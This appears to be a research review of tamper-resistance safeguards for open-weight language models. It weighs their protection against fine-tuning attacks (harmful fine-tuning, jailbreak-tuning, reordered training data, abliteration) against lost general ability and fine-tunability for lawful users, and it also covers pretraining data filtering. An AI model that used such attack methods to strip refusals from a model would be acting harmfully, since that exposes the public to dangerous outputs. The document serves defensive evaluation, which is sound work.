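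The refusal version of TAR also offered little protection. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the original model. Before tampering, they succeeded 31.4 percent of the time on the TAR model and 14.7 percent on the original, so the safeguard made it easier for casual users who only write prompts to get harmful answers.

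### Which part of TAR does the damage

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested biosecurity versions with only one of TAR's two phases, either the initial safeguard or the later training against simulated attacks. They tested four simpler methods as well, all of which suppress restricted knowledge without simulating attacks.

| Method | General accuracy lost (points) | Restricted questions right, before attack | Restricted questions right, after attacks |
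|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 1.5 | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Min Posterior | 1.7 | 50.4% | 66.0% |
| LLMU | 1.8 | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| Max Entropy | 2.3 | 33.2% | 65.8% |
| TAR, first phase only | 7.6 | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| TAR, second phase only | 4.8 | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TAR, both phases | 12.6 | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Nearly all of the tamper resistance comes from the second phase, which on its own lowers the general-ability score by 4.8 points. The first phase lowers the score more and adds almost no protection against attackers who fine-tune, but it is still needed. Without it, the model answers 47.3 percent of the restricted questions before any attack, so a casual user could get much of the knowledge just by asking.

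A different first phase might reduce TAR's loss of general ability. LLMU suppresses restricted knowledge almost as well before an attack and lowers general ability by 1.8 points, compared with 7.6 for TAR's own first phase. The losses from TAR's two phases roughly add up (7.6 + 4.8 = 12.4, against a measured 12.6). If they also added up for LLMU followed by TAR's second phase, the total would be under 7 points. This is an extrapolation, and the two might interfere with each other, but it suggests that this much resistance doesn't require a 12.6-point loss.

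### An independent test

Developers of defences have usually chosen their own attacks, their own measure of harm and their own test of general ability, which makes their results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put different defences through the same tests. It has nine forms of tampering:

- harmful fine-tuning, of all the weights or with LoRA;
- harmful fine-tuning in French;
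- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which adds a set phrase or framing to the harmful examples;
- an attack that adjusts the model's internal representation of a prompt and leaves the weights alone;
- harmless fine-tuning, of all the weights or with LoRA, to see whether it erodes refusals by accident.

For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the team ran 40 trials with different settings, including learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and runs of up to 1,024 steps. They kept the trial that produced the most harmful model without lowering its general score by more than a tenth. This is closer to what a skilled practitioner would do than a single run with fixed settings. The harmfulness score depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are.

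General ability was the score on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options and more reasoning. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 0.45. The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored 0.18 before any tampering, while the other four defended versions of the same model scored at least 0.40. With 560 questions, the sampling error on each score is only about two percentage points, so chance can't explain TAR's 27-point drop.

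Some of the loss came from formatting errors. In 22 percent of its responses, the TAR model did not give an answer letter, usually writing out one of the options in words instead, and the marking program counted these responses as wrong. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight points of the drop to these errors, although re-marking with a language model raised the score only from 18 to 24 percent. By either estimate, about 20 points of the loss come from wrong answers. The formatting errors would also be a problem for a business that feeds the model's output into other software.

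TAR protected the model to some extent. It lowered the harmfulness of the worst successful attack from 0.88 to 0.76, and after malicious attacks the model still refused 38 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 10 percent for the undefended version. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the grader. A second grading model showed a considerably larger benefit, with average harmfulness after malicious attacks of 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model.

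These harmfulness scores probably make TAR look slightly better than it is, because vague or incoherent answers also lower them. The limit on lost ability is also measured relative to the defended model, so an attacker who preserves TAR's general ability ends up with a model that scores around 0.16. The lost capability therefore affects attackers as well as lawful users, but it deters an attacker only if no better model is available.

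### Why the two figures for TAR differ

The disagreement is clearer when both results are expressed as the share of the above-chance score that was lost. Guessing gives about 10 percent on MMLU-Pro, so the undefended model scored about 35 points above chance and the TAR model scored 8, or 14 with more lenient marking. The TAR model therefore lost between 60 and 77 percent of the original's above-chance score, compared with 30 percent in its developers' test of the biosecurity version.

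The harder exam probably explains much of the gap. Damage that is tolerable on a question requiring one fact can ruin an answer that requires several steps. If a safeguarded model gets each step right 70 percent as often as the original, it gets three steps right only 34 percent as often (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Real questions don't divide into equal, independent steps, but this effect would produce a gap of about the size observed.

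The choice of subjects matters less. Tamirisa and colleagues left out subjects close to the restricted one, whereas MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects include biology. If all 14 had equal weight and similar scores, reducing the model to guessing in three of them would lower the overall score by 7.5 points, well short of 27.

The two teams may also have tested different weights. Tamirisa and colleagues retrained TAR after its first release, and Hossain and colleagues do not specify which version they tested. Hossain and colleagues compare their score for TAR with the one Tamirisa and colleagues reported for the biosecurity safeguard, and treat the two as consistent because both show a loss of real ability.

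Both figures are correct, but the developers' figure is a poor guide for anyone who wants the model to reason. A firm that uses the model to look up simple facts might notice a modest decline, while one that needs it to work through problems and return answers in a fixed format could find it nearly useless.

### Defences that cost a lot and protect little

If defences gained their resistance by reducing a model's general ability, the ones that reduced it most should also be the most resistant. Hossain and colleagues tested a wider range of defences, applying seven to each of Llama-3-8B, its instruction-trained version and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They used the settings each defence's developers recommended, with a few changes where those did not work, and then ran the full set of attacks.

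The defences CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, slightly worse than guessing, because the models often failed to answer the question. Yet the models' average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Booster, which is designed to reduce how much an attacker gains from each training step, lowered the instruction-trained Llama's score by 14 points and left its average harmfulness after attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Hossain and colleagues' rebuilt version of TAR lowered average harmfulness after attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on the same Llama and had no effect on the other two models.

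Some defences preserved general ability but did almost nothing against these attacks. One released model was protected with CRL, which groups the model's internal states on harmful prompts together so that it can't answer them in detail. It kept the original's score of about 0.45, but its average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as with no defence.

A large loss of general ability is therefore no evidence of strong protection. Strong protection may still require a large loss, since no defence in TamperBench combined strong resistance to full-strength attacks with a small one. SpecDef, which raises curvature, keeps general scores almost intact but shifts the burden to people who want to fine-tune.

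The collapse of CTRL and T-Vaccine may not be inherent in either method. CTRL rewrites training data to make it safer. When Hossain and colleagues trained a model on the same mixture of data without the rewriting, it scored even lower, at 0.03. The damage therefore seems to come from the data or the training settings, which a developer could change. CTRL's own test of helpfulness showed no comparable loss, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

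The T-Vaccine paper measured usefulness only after fine-tuning the model on a specific task. A model can do well on that test and still be of little use to someone who downloads it and uses it without fine-tuning. In TamperBench, the T-Vaccine models copied example answers from the prompt, stopped before reaching an answer, or refused harmless questions. Some of this may not matter to a business that fine-tunes the model on one narrow task.

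A smaller study found a similar pattern for TAR. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) attacked eleven models with biology data for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each test, they multiplied the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model got wrong (safety) by its average accuracy on three general tests (capability), then averaged the products over the attack. A model scores well only if it stays safe and capable at the same time.

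TAR came last with a score of 0.145 (0.161 elsewhere in the same paper), below even an undefended one-billion-parameter Llama, at 0.194. Its average safety was very high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. These are averages over an attack, and TAR models are known to lose general ability when attacked, so they don't show how much capability TAR had already lost at release.

The safety figure is itself suspicious. A score of 0.917 means the model got only 8.3 percent of the WMDP questions right, when guessing among four options would give about 25 percent. A model that had merely forgotten the subject should still do about that well. The TAR model probably failed to produce valid answers, much as it did in TamperBench, and was scored as safe for that reason.

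Two other defended Llama models scored 0.321 (latent adversarial training) and 0.297 (representation rerouting). An undefended Llama from a slightly later release scored 0.316. When Dahlgren and Muhamed changed the number of examples per training step from eight to four, the undefended model's score changed by 0.022, which is more than the gap between it and either defended model. Neither defence therefore made a clear difference on this test. The study used only 100 questions per examination, so it could easily have missed small effects.

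### How durable the protection is

Whether a loss of general ability is worth accepting depends on how long the protection lasts, and early claims about this were too optimistic. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal states on harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Some attacks succeeded when Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and settings but shuffled the order of the training examples and repeated each attack five times.

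They found the same weakness in TAR, which its developers had first presented as resistant to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Small changes to the training program, the attack's settings or the wording of test prompts could also change the result. An attacker can try as many variations as their budget allows and needs only one to work, so an average over a few fixed attacks overstates the protection.

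Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed the problem and traced it to a software library that had overridden their random settings, so their test attacks had presented the data in the same orders used in training. After they corrected this, TAR held up consistently for 500 steps but became unpredictable by 1,000. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps. The model loses the same amount of general ability whether the protection lasts for 500 steps or 5,000.

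Qi and colleagues also warn that evaluations can miss a safeguard's side effects, and that documenting them fully takes considerable work. WMDP scores do not always reflect whether a model has lost the knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that supposedly unlearned information was often easy to recover. They recommend that developers claim resistance only to a stated kind of attack, as safe ratings do. One such rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would be more useful to a buyer if it also stated the loss of general ability.

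### Larger models and other abilities

Most of this evidence comes from models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Hossain and colleagues also attacked Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found both about as easy to tamper with as smaller models in the same families. Neither had an added defence, so these tests don't show how much general ability a defence would remove at that size. TAR also takes a lot of computing power to apply. Training the eight-billion-parameter version took eight high-end processors, and its developers list the computing needed for larger models as an open problem.

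*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its author knew of no rigorous study of how the resistance of different safeguards changes with model size. A larger model might lose less general ability if it has more room to keep restricted and lawful knowledge apart, or lose more if it connects them more closely. Extrapolating TAR's 12.6 points, or TamperBench's 27, to a model ten times the size would be a guess.

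TamperBench, whose experiments cover only refusal safeguards, uses MMLU-Pro to measure general ability. That is reasonable for many uses. In 28 cases where tampering lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at least a tenth, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least a tenth 79 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the test. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes in scores on LAB-Bench, which tests practical skills in biology research. A vaccine laboratory therefore couldn't tell from a good MMLU-Pro score whether a safeguarded model was still fit for its work.

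## How well do safeguarded models learn harmless tasks, and what do their users gain?

A model's benchmark scores at release are a poor guide to how well it will learn something new, so fine-tunability needs separate tests. Few developers have published any. The TAR, RepNoise and SEAM papers all report that their safeguarded models can still learn harmless tasks, and where an unprotected model was trained for comparison, the safeguarded model did almost as well. But the tasks were short and had little to do with any restricted subject, so the results are more reassuring for a legal-aid office than for a vaccine laboratory, whose work is closer to what the safeguards restrict.

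### TAR's economics test

Tamirisa and colleagues chose economics because it is unrelated to weapons. They fine-tuned each of the TAR models with restricted biology and chemistry knowledge on a collection of economics texts, going through the data twice. They measured learning with MMLU's high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics questions, and used WMDP to check whether the restricted knowledge had come back.

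| Restricted subject | Economics, before | Economics, after | Restricted questions, before | Restricted questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Chemistry | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

Both models improved by four or five points, while their scores on restricted questions stayed close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. This rules out the worst case, in which TAR resists tampering by making the model impossible to train.

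The test can't show how the safeguard affected performance after training, because Tamirisa and colleagues give no result for the original Llama model trained on the same texts. The original might have gained more or less than the TAR model's five points. They also don't give the original's economics score before training, but it averaged 67.3 percent across all subjects outside biology. If its economics score was close to that average, the TAR model still scored lower after training than the original did before training. In that case, some of the TAR model's gain may have come from recovering knowledge that the safeguard had damaged.

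The training also used a fairly low learning rate, 0.000002, which is a tenth of the rate in one of the team's own attacks on the biology model. A lower rate changes the weights less at each step, which limits both how much the model can learn in a short run and how much the training can disturb the safeguard. A user who needs faster or larger changes can't assume that TAR would allow them.

### Tests with an unprotected model alongside

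*Representation Noising* reports a better-designed test. Domenic Rosati's team fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7b-chat and the RepNoise version on five tasks from GEM, a collection of text-generation benchmarks. The tasks involve converting between structured data and short passages of text. Both models went through each training set once, at a learning rate of 0.00008. The score, ROUGE-1, measures how many individual words the output shares with a reference answer.

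Wang and colleagues compared SEAM with the original Llama 2 on four other tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive (SST2), sorting news stories by topic (AGNEWS), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and following general instructions (AlpacaEval). The table shows their scores out of 100 after fine-tuning. A negative cost means the safeguarded model did better.

| Safeguard | Task | Original | Safeguarded | Fine-tunability cost |
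|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | ViGGO | 83 | 83 | 0 |
| RepNoise | E2E NLG | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| RepNoise | DART | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| RepNoise | CACAPO | 66 | 67 | −1 |
| RepNoise | Conversational Weather | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| SEAM | SST2 | 94.0 | 94.4 | −0.4 |
| SEAM | AGNEWS | 90.0 | 89.7 | 0.3 |
| SEAM | GSM8K | 18.8 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| SEAM | AlpacaEval | 40.4 | 43.7 | −3.3 |

The largest drop is 1.5 points, on mathematics. Even with 1,000 test questions, the sampling error on that difference would be about 1.7 points, so the drop may be entirely due to chance.

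The RepNoise result is the more informative of the two because the models had a lot to learn. On ViGGO, the original model's score rose from 19 to 83 and the RepNoise version's from 20 to 83. For SEAM, Wang and colleagues list only the scores after training, so it is unclear how much either model learned. A chat model can probably judge film reviews fairly well without further training, so a safeguard that hindered learning would barely lower its score on that task.

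SEAM's test also used Llama 2, which the safeguard had hardly damaged. SEAM lowered Llama 2's average score on four general tests by only 0.8 points, but it lowered the average of a newer eight-billion-parameter Llama by 6.3 points. The newer model's ability to learn harmless tasks could be quite different.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, used the same four tasks as Wang and colleagues, but they aimed to protect a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, some of whose data contains harmful examples. Their method simulates one step of harmful training and adjusts the model so that the step reduces the harmful loss as little as possible. They report that Booster lowered harmfulness by up to 17 percentage points compared with an earlier defence called Vaccine, and by up to 20 compared with RepNoise, with about the same accuracy on the customers' tasks. That comparison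 is mostly useful for choosing between defences, because a safeguarded model can be as accurate as other safeguarded models and still be less accurate than one with no safeguard.

The defences with the best results on harmless learning have weaker evidence of protection than some others. RepNoise failed in outside tests when the testers merely shuffled the training data. In Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 74.5 percent of the time after fine-tuning attacks. Hossain and colleagues found that malicious attacks were little affected by Booster or by SDD, a defence meant to lower the quality of a model's answers when someone trains it on harmful data. SEAM's resistance to fine-tuning looks strong in its developers' own tests, but they also found that abliteration works about as well on it as on the original model unless they add another round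 of refusal training.

A safeguard that does little can easily leave a model trainable. A comparison with an unprotected model would therefore be most informative for TAR, because outside testers found that it offers some real protection. TAR is the only one of these safeguards that lacks such a comparison.

### Tasks missing from the tests

Apart from TAR's economics texts, the harmless tasks in these tests have short inputs and outputs. Many require the model to learn a format, such as replying with one of two labels or turning a record into a sentence. A small change to the weights is often enough for that, because the model can already handle the language and most of the content.

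Teaching a model a language it barely knows, such as Welsh or Yoruba, takes more data and more training steps than fine-tuning it on film reviews, and it moves the weights further from their released values. A safeguard designed to withstand long training runs has to shape a wide region around those values, and training that moves the weights far through that region is more likely to run into trouble. This is a guess based on how the methods work, but it is a reason not to assume that results on film reviews will hold for new languages.

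None of the tests covers long documents or programming either. A law firm might want a model that can follow an argument through a 200-page contract, and software companies routinely adapt models to their own code. Code would be an especially useful test for safeguards that restrict hacking knowledge, because fixing security flaws and exploiting them involve many of the same concepts.

Reinforcement learning is another gap. In this kind of training, the user rewards the model when its own attempts succeed, for example when a program it has written passes a set of checks, rather than giving it example answers to learn from. Wang and colleagues mention Token Buncher, a 2026 method that makes a model self-destruct under harmful reinforcement learning. Anyone using reinforcement learning for a harmless purpose would want to know whether such a method ever triggers by mistake.

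Biomedical data is the most serious omission. The strongest argument for restricting a model's knowledge is the risk of biological weapons, and the users most exposed to side effects are people who work in medicine and biology. TAR's developers showed that a model with restricted biology knowledge can learn economics. They could have fine-tuned the same model on papers about vaccine trials, and that result would have been far more useful to those users.

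### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts by giving both models the same amount of compute and comparing their scores at several points during training. The immunization framework's trainability condition concerns the number of steps each model needs, but the RepNoise and SEAM tests compare scores at the end. If both models have stopped improving by then, a model that learned slowly looks as good as one that learned quickly. Suppose the original model reaches its final score of 83 on ViGGO after a tenth of the data, and the safeguarded model reaches the same final score only after nine-tenths. A company with a large dataset wouldn't notice the difference, but a clinic with 200 examples would end up with a much worse model if it used the safeguarded one. Recording scores after 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps would reveal the difference in learning speed.

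Both models also need a search for good training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per step. The tester should try the same number of settings on each model, over the same range. Two gaps are worth reporting: one with an ordinary published recipe and one with the best settings found for each model. A hobbyist following a tutorial would face the first gap, while a firm with an experienced engineer could reduce it to the second. The gap might be large with the published recipe and almost disappear after a careful search.

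The search has a price of its own, which the score doesn't include. Total effort is roughly

number of settings tried × steps per attempt

Suppose the legal-aid office gets a good result from the original model after three attempts of 1,000 steps each, or 3,000 in total. The safeguarded model takes twelve attempts of 1,500 steps, or 18,000. If both models end up sorting letters equally well, the gap in scores is zero, but the office has used six times as much computing with the safeguarded model and probably several more days of someone's time. For a small organisation, the extra time may be the bigger problem.

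Testers should repeat each run with the training examples in a different order. Order changed the outcome of attacks on both TAR and RepNoise, and it could affect harmless training too. A legitimate user usually trains once or twice and keeps the result, so an occasional failed run matters even if the average result is good.

The tasks should range from far to near. For a model with restricted biology, a reasonable set might be:

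| Distance from the restricted subject | Example task | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Far | Sorting tenants' letters | The safeguard hinders training in general |
| Middle | Summarising hospital discharge letters | It affects features used across medicine |
| Near | Extracting results from vaccine-trial papers | It affects lawful research on infectious disease |
| Adjacent | Answering questions on ordinary virology | It has removed or blocked lawful specialist knowledge |

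The gap will probably grow down the table, because training on tasks closer to the harmful ones changes the weights in ways more like an attacker's training would. We don't know how fast it grows, and this matters because if the gap were near zero for the first three tasks, a developer could reasonably tell most medical users not to worry.

After each harmless run, the tester should repeat the test of restricted knowledge. If training on ordinary virology closes the gap but also returns WMDP accuracy to its original level, it has produced a good model for the user but removed the safeguard. The tester should include a small share of restricted documents in at least one run, because real datasets contain them, and measure how well the model learned the harmless part.

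These experiments would not require an unusual amount of compute for the field. Testing two models on four tasks, with 40 settings per task, would take 320 runs. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each of nine attacks on 21 models, a total of 7,560 runs. Researchers have already put far more effort into finding the settings that best suit an attacker than they would need to find those that best suit a legitimate user.

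### How users lose safeguards by accident

The same users may also benefit from a durable safeguard, because fine-tuning can unintentionally remove a model's refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in a 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* A company might train a model on ordinary customer questions and find that it now answers questions it used to refuse.

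One explanation is that harmless and harmful training push many weights the same way. Another comes from a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities and leaves them intact. Refusal training would then depend on a small, localised part of the model's internal structure. The survey uses this to explain why deliberate attacks are so efficient, but it would also help to explain accidents, because training that changes that part for an unrelated reason would weaken refusals too.

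Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always make a model more harmful, though. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on film reviews alone and saw little change in its harmfulness. Rosati's team found the same when they trained the original Llama 2 on the GEM tasks, and its harmfulness score stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Wang and colleagues' test, the original model's harmfulness was 5.0 percent even after fine-tuning on the general instructions in Alpaca.

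When Wang and colleagues used LoRA to train the original Llama 2 on 2,000 harmless questions that merely sound sensitive, its refusal rate on unsafe questions fell from 100 to 90 percent. This is probably because the training data taught the model to answer questions that resemble dangerous ones. Hossain and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning raised harmfulness with little loss of general ability, but they searched for the settings that did the most damage. The risk seems to depend heavily on the data and settings. It is probably low for a model that learns to sort letters and higher for one that learns to answer all kinds of questions from the public.

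Harmless training also made Llama 2 easier to attack. Rosati's team attacked the GEM-trained models with 1,000 harmful examples, which raised the models' harmfulness to between 0.55 and 0.75. The same attack had raised the original Llama 2, with no earlier fine-tuning, to 0.47. A fine-tuned model that a company publishes may therefore be easier to attack than the original, even if it refuses harmful requests in the company's own tests.

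### How much the safeguards help

The most relevant independent result comes from Hossain and colleagues' tests of CRL. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model's average harmfulness score was 0.26, about a quarter lower than the undefended model's 0.35. CRL gave no protection against malicious attacks, but it could still help legitimate users.

Both figures are higher than a typical user should expect, because they come from the most damaging settings Hossain and colleagues found. A business that trains once with sensible settings would probably get a safer model in either case, and the benefit of CRL might be smaller than 0.09.

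SEAM did better in its developers' own test. After the training on sensitive-sounding questions, it refused 98 percent of unsafe requests and wrongly refused 8 percent of safe ones, compared with 90 percent and 14 percent for the original model. The difference was larger when 5 percent of the training examples were harmful, with the original's harmfulness rising to 27.5 percent and SEAM's to 5.5 percent. This could matter a lot to a company that trains on raw customer conversations, since a few abusive or dangerous exchanges among thousands are easy to miss.

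RepNoise reduced the hidden damage. After GEM training and then the attack with 1,000 harmful examples, the RepNoise models scored 0.08 or less for harmfulness on four of the five tasks and 0.27 on the other, CACAPO. Rosati's team took the CACAPO result as a sign that more harmless training could eventually undo the defence. After training on E2E NLG, the RepNoise model also scored 0.16 for harmfulness before any attack, compared with 0.05 for the original. These are single results from a defence that stronger attacks can break, but accidental damage is much easier to prevent than a determined attack, because nobody is searching for settings that defeat the safeguard.

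### Which businesses would accept a loss

Whether the protection is worth a weaker model depends on what the business uses the model for. The legal-aid office would gain almost nothing from the protection. Its software reads only one of a dozen labels from the model, so the model can't give a tenant dangerous instructions. Any loss of accuracy would therefore outweigh the benefit to the office.

Suppose instead that a tutoring company's public chatbot handles a million conversations a year, and that 100 of them, or one in 10,000, include a dangerous request. At the refusal rates from Wang and colleagues' test, the unprotected model would answer 10 of these requests and the safeguarded one 2. If each harmful answer costs the company $5,000 in complaints and staff time, the safeguard saves $40,000 a year. Suppose also that a wrong answer to an ordinary question costs $1 on average. Each percentage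 point of lost accuracy then costs $10,000 for 10,000 more wrong answers, so the company should accept a loss of up to four points.

These prices are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If one harmful answer to a child cost the company $50,000, it should accept a loss of up to 40 points, though with a loss that large it would do better to buy a different model. At the lower price, a loss as large as the 12.6 points in TAR's biology test would cost three times what the safeguard saves. CRL would be an easy choice at either price if the CRL model learns the company's task as well as the original does, since the two scored about the same on general ability.

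The company has other options, so it should be willing to give up less for a tamper-resistant safeguard. It controls its own training and wants the refusals to survive, so it doesn't need protection against deliberate removal. Wang and colleagues list several measures for this situation, including mixing examples of refusals into the training data, filtering out harmful examples and limiting how much the weights can change. The company can also filter the chatbot's inputs and outputs, and it has no reason to disable those filters. A developer of open-weight models can't rely on any of these measures because an attacker would leave them out.

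Firms with a competent safety team would therefore gain little extra from protection built into the weights. It would most help small organisations, such as a patient-advice charity or a town council with a chatbot for residents, that offer a fine-tuned model to the public without knowing that fine-tuning can weaken its refusals. Because they don't know about this risk, they are also the least likely to look for a safeguarded model. A developer could protect them by making the safeguard the default, but only if it had so few drawbacks for them that they had no reason to switch to something else.

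## Does filtering the training data avoid the cost?

Data filtering burdens ordinary users less than the safeguards described so far. It removes documents before training so that the model never learns what they contain, whereas TAR and SEAM shape the weights so that later training fails. A legal-aid office should therefore be able to fine-tune a filtered model about as easily as an unfiltered one, but a virologist may find that the model never learned part of her subject.

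### How the filter works

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models read about 500 billion tokens of web text, then another 50 billion in a final phase with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The filter had two stages:

1. **Keywords.** A large language model went through 15,231 papers on biology related to weapons and extracted technical terms, which a second pass cut down to 6,178. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks.
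2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read everything the keywords had caught and estimated how likely each document was to contain restricted knowledge. The team removed documents that scored above a threshold.

Building both stages and running them on all the data took 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model.

The strict version of the filter removed every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 percent of the web text and 9.4 percent of the final-phase data. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase only, where it removed 5.0 percent of the data. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

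| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |

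The strict filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU is the largest on any general test. That is about 9 percent of the unfiltered model's above-chance score, compared with 30 percent for TAR's biology safeguard. Some of these differences are probably noise. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 47.1 in this comparison and 51.9 in another from the same paper, so the milder filter's gain on that test isn't evidence that filtering improves reading.

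*Deep Ignorance* also contains something close to a test of fine-tunability. To check that the filtered model wasn't failing WMDP merely because it was unused to multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained it and the unfiltered model on almost 99,000 practice questions. Afterwards the filtered model was 2.0 points behind the unfiltered model on MMLU, up from 1.0 before, and within about half a point of it on the other three general tests. On LAMBADA, the filtered model gained 7.6 points and the unfiltered model gained 9.7, which left them level. The result covers only one task at one setting, but it fits the expectation that filtering leaves a model's ability to learn unrelated material more or less intact.

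These models were weak for their size, which limits how far the results extend. A model that would otherwise have learned more biology could lose more from filtering. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the full WMDP biology test. It scored 52.8 percent, while Llama 3.1, a Meta model of similar size, scores 72.4 percent.

Filtering is also suited only to restricting what a model knows. O'Brien's team examined two smaller models from another group, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly more resistant than the other to fine-tuning attacks on its refusals, and was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of harmful examples. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. A developer who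 wants lasting refusals still needs one of the other safeguards, along with its costs.

### What specialists lose

The filter was designed to lower WMDP scores, but the drop is also the best available measure of what lawful specialists lose. WMDP's questions are meant to be harmless in themselves, and many cover ordinary professional knowledge. One of its six biology topics is viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapists use to carry genes into patients' cells.

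O'Brien's team used a harder subset of the test that left out questions other models could answer from the options alone. On the full test, always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent. With the options shown, filtering removed 42 to 50 percent of the model's above-chance score. With the options hidden, so that the model had to judge how likely each answer was without seeing the others, the strict filter removed all of the above-chance score and the milder filter removed 84 percent.

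The effect on related lawful subjects is less clear. The team tested school and college biology separately, but left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of that measure because they overlap with WMDP. That makes sense for judging whether a filter works as intended, but those questions matter most to a virologist deciding whether to use the model. The paper's claim of no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology.

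A random sample of 100 of the filter's keywords includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells", the HIV drug elvitegravir, Newcastle disease virus (which infects poultry), "immunosuppressive therapies" and even "bioinformatics". The strict filter excluded any paper containing at least two listed terms, so the training data would have lost some of the literature that vaccine developers, HIV doctors and poultry vets use.

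Even the milder filter removed a good deal of medicine. The paper prints two randomly chosen removals from each data source, among them:

- a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease;
- a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients;
- a report on why the body rejects transplanted lungs;
- an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics.

Others had nothing to do with biology, such as a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, text about a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from copying. The team deliberately erred towards removing too much and says its filters probably catch many harmless documents. On a test set that mixed scientific papers with web pages, the keyword list caught 98 percent of the restricted documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were restricted.

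Part of the specialists' loss comes from crude filtering, and a developer could reduce that part. The classifier removed any document it scored as more than about 1 percent likely to be restricted. With the threshold at 50 percent, it would have removed about 1 percent of the web text and 2 percent of the final phase. O'Brien's team expects better classifiers to make fewer mistakes, but developers would still have to decide what to do with a paper that is useful to both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker.

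Toxicologists would face the same problem if a developer filtered chemistry out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* covers only biology, so the size of their loss is unknown. It could easily be as large as in biology, because a poisons unit treating a farm worker exposed to pesticide needs the same facts as someone using a substance as a weapon, such as the lethal dose and how the body absorbs it.

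A filtered model has no earlier version without the safeguard, so biosecurity evaluators lose a point of comparison. Measuring the filter's benefits or drawbacks requires training a second model on unfiltered data, which took about 15,600 processor-hours even at this small scale. O'Brien's team did so and published both models, along with more than a dozen variants, but few commercial developers would pay to train a large model twice. The same expense makes mistakes hard to correct. If users discover that a filter has removed too much, the developer must either retrain the model from the start or teach it the missing subject afterwards.

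### Filtering in biological models

The most direct measurements of specialist loss come from models trained on proteins instead of English. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. Researchers use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

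One of their tests uses laboratory experiments that measured how well many mutated versions of a protein worked. The score is the correlation between the model's ranking of the mutations and the laboratory's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. For the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score on 31 viral experiments by 0.124. Scores on 186 non-viral experiments hardly changed.

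The loss to virologists also varied widely by virus family. The correlation dropped by 0.342 across six experiments on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 across nine on the influenza family. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering generally did the most damage where the unfiltered model performed best, and it performed best on retroviruses.

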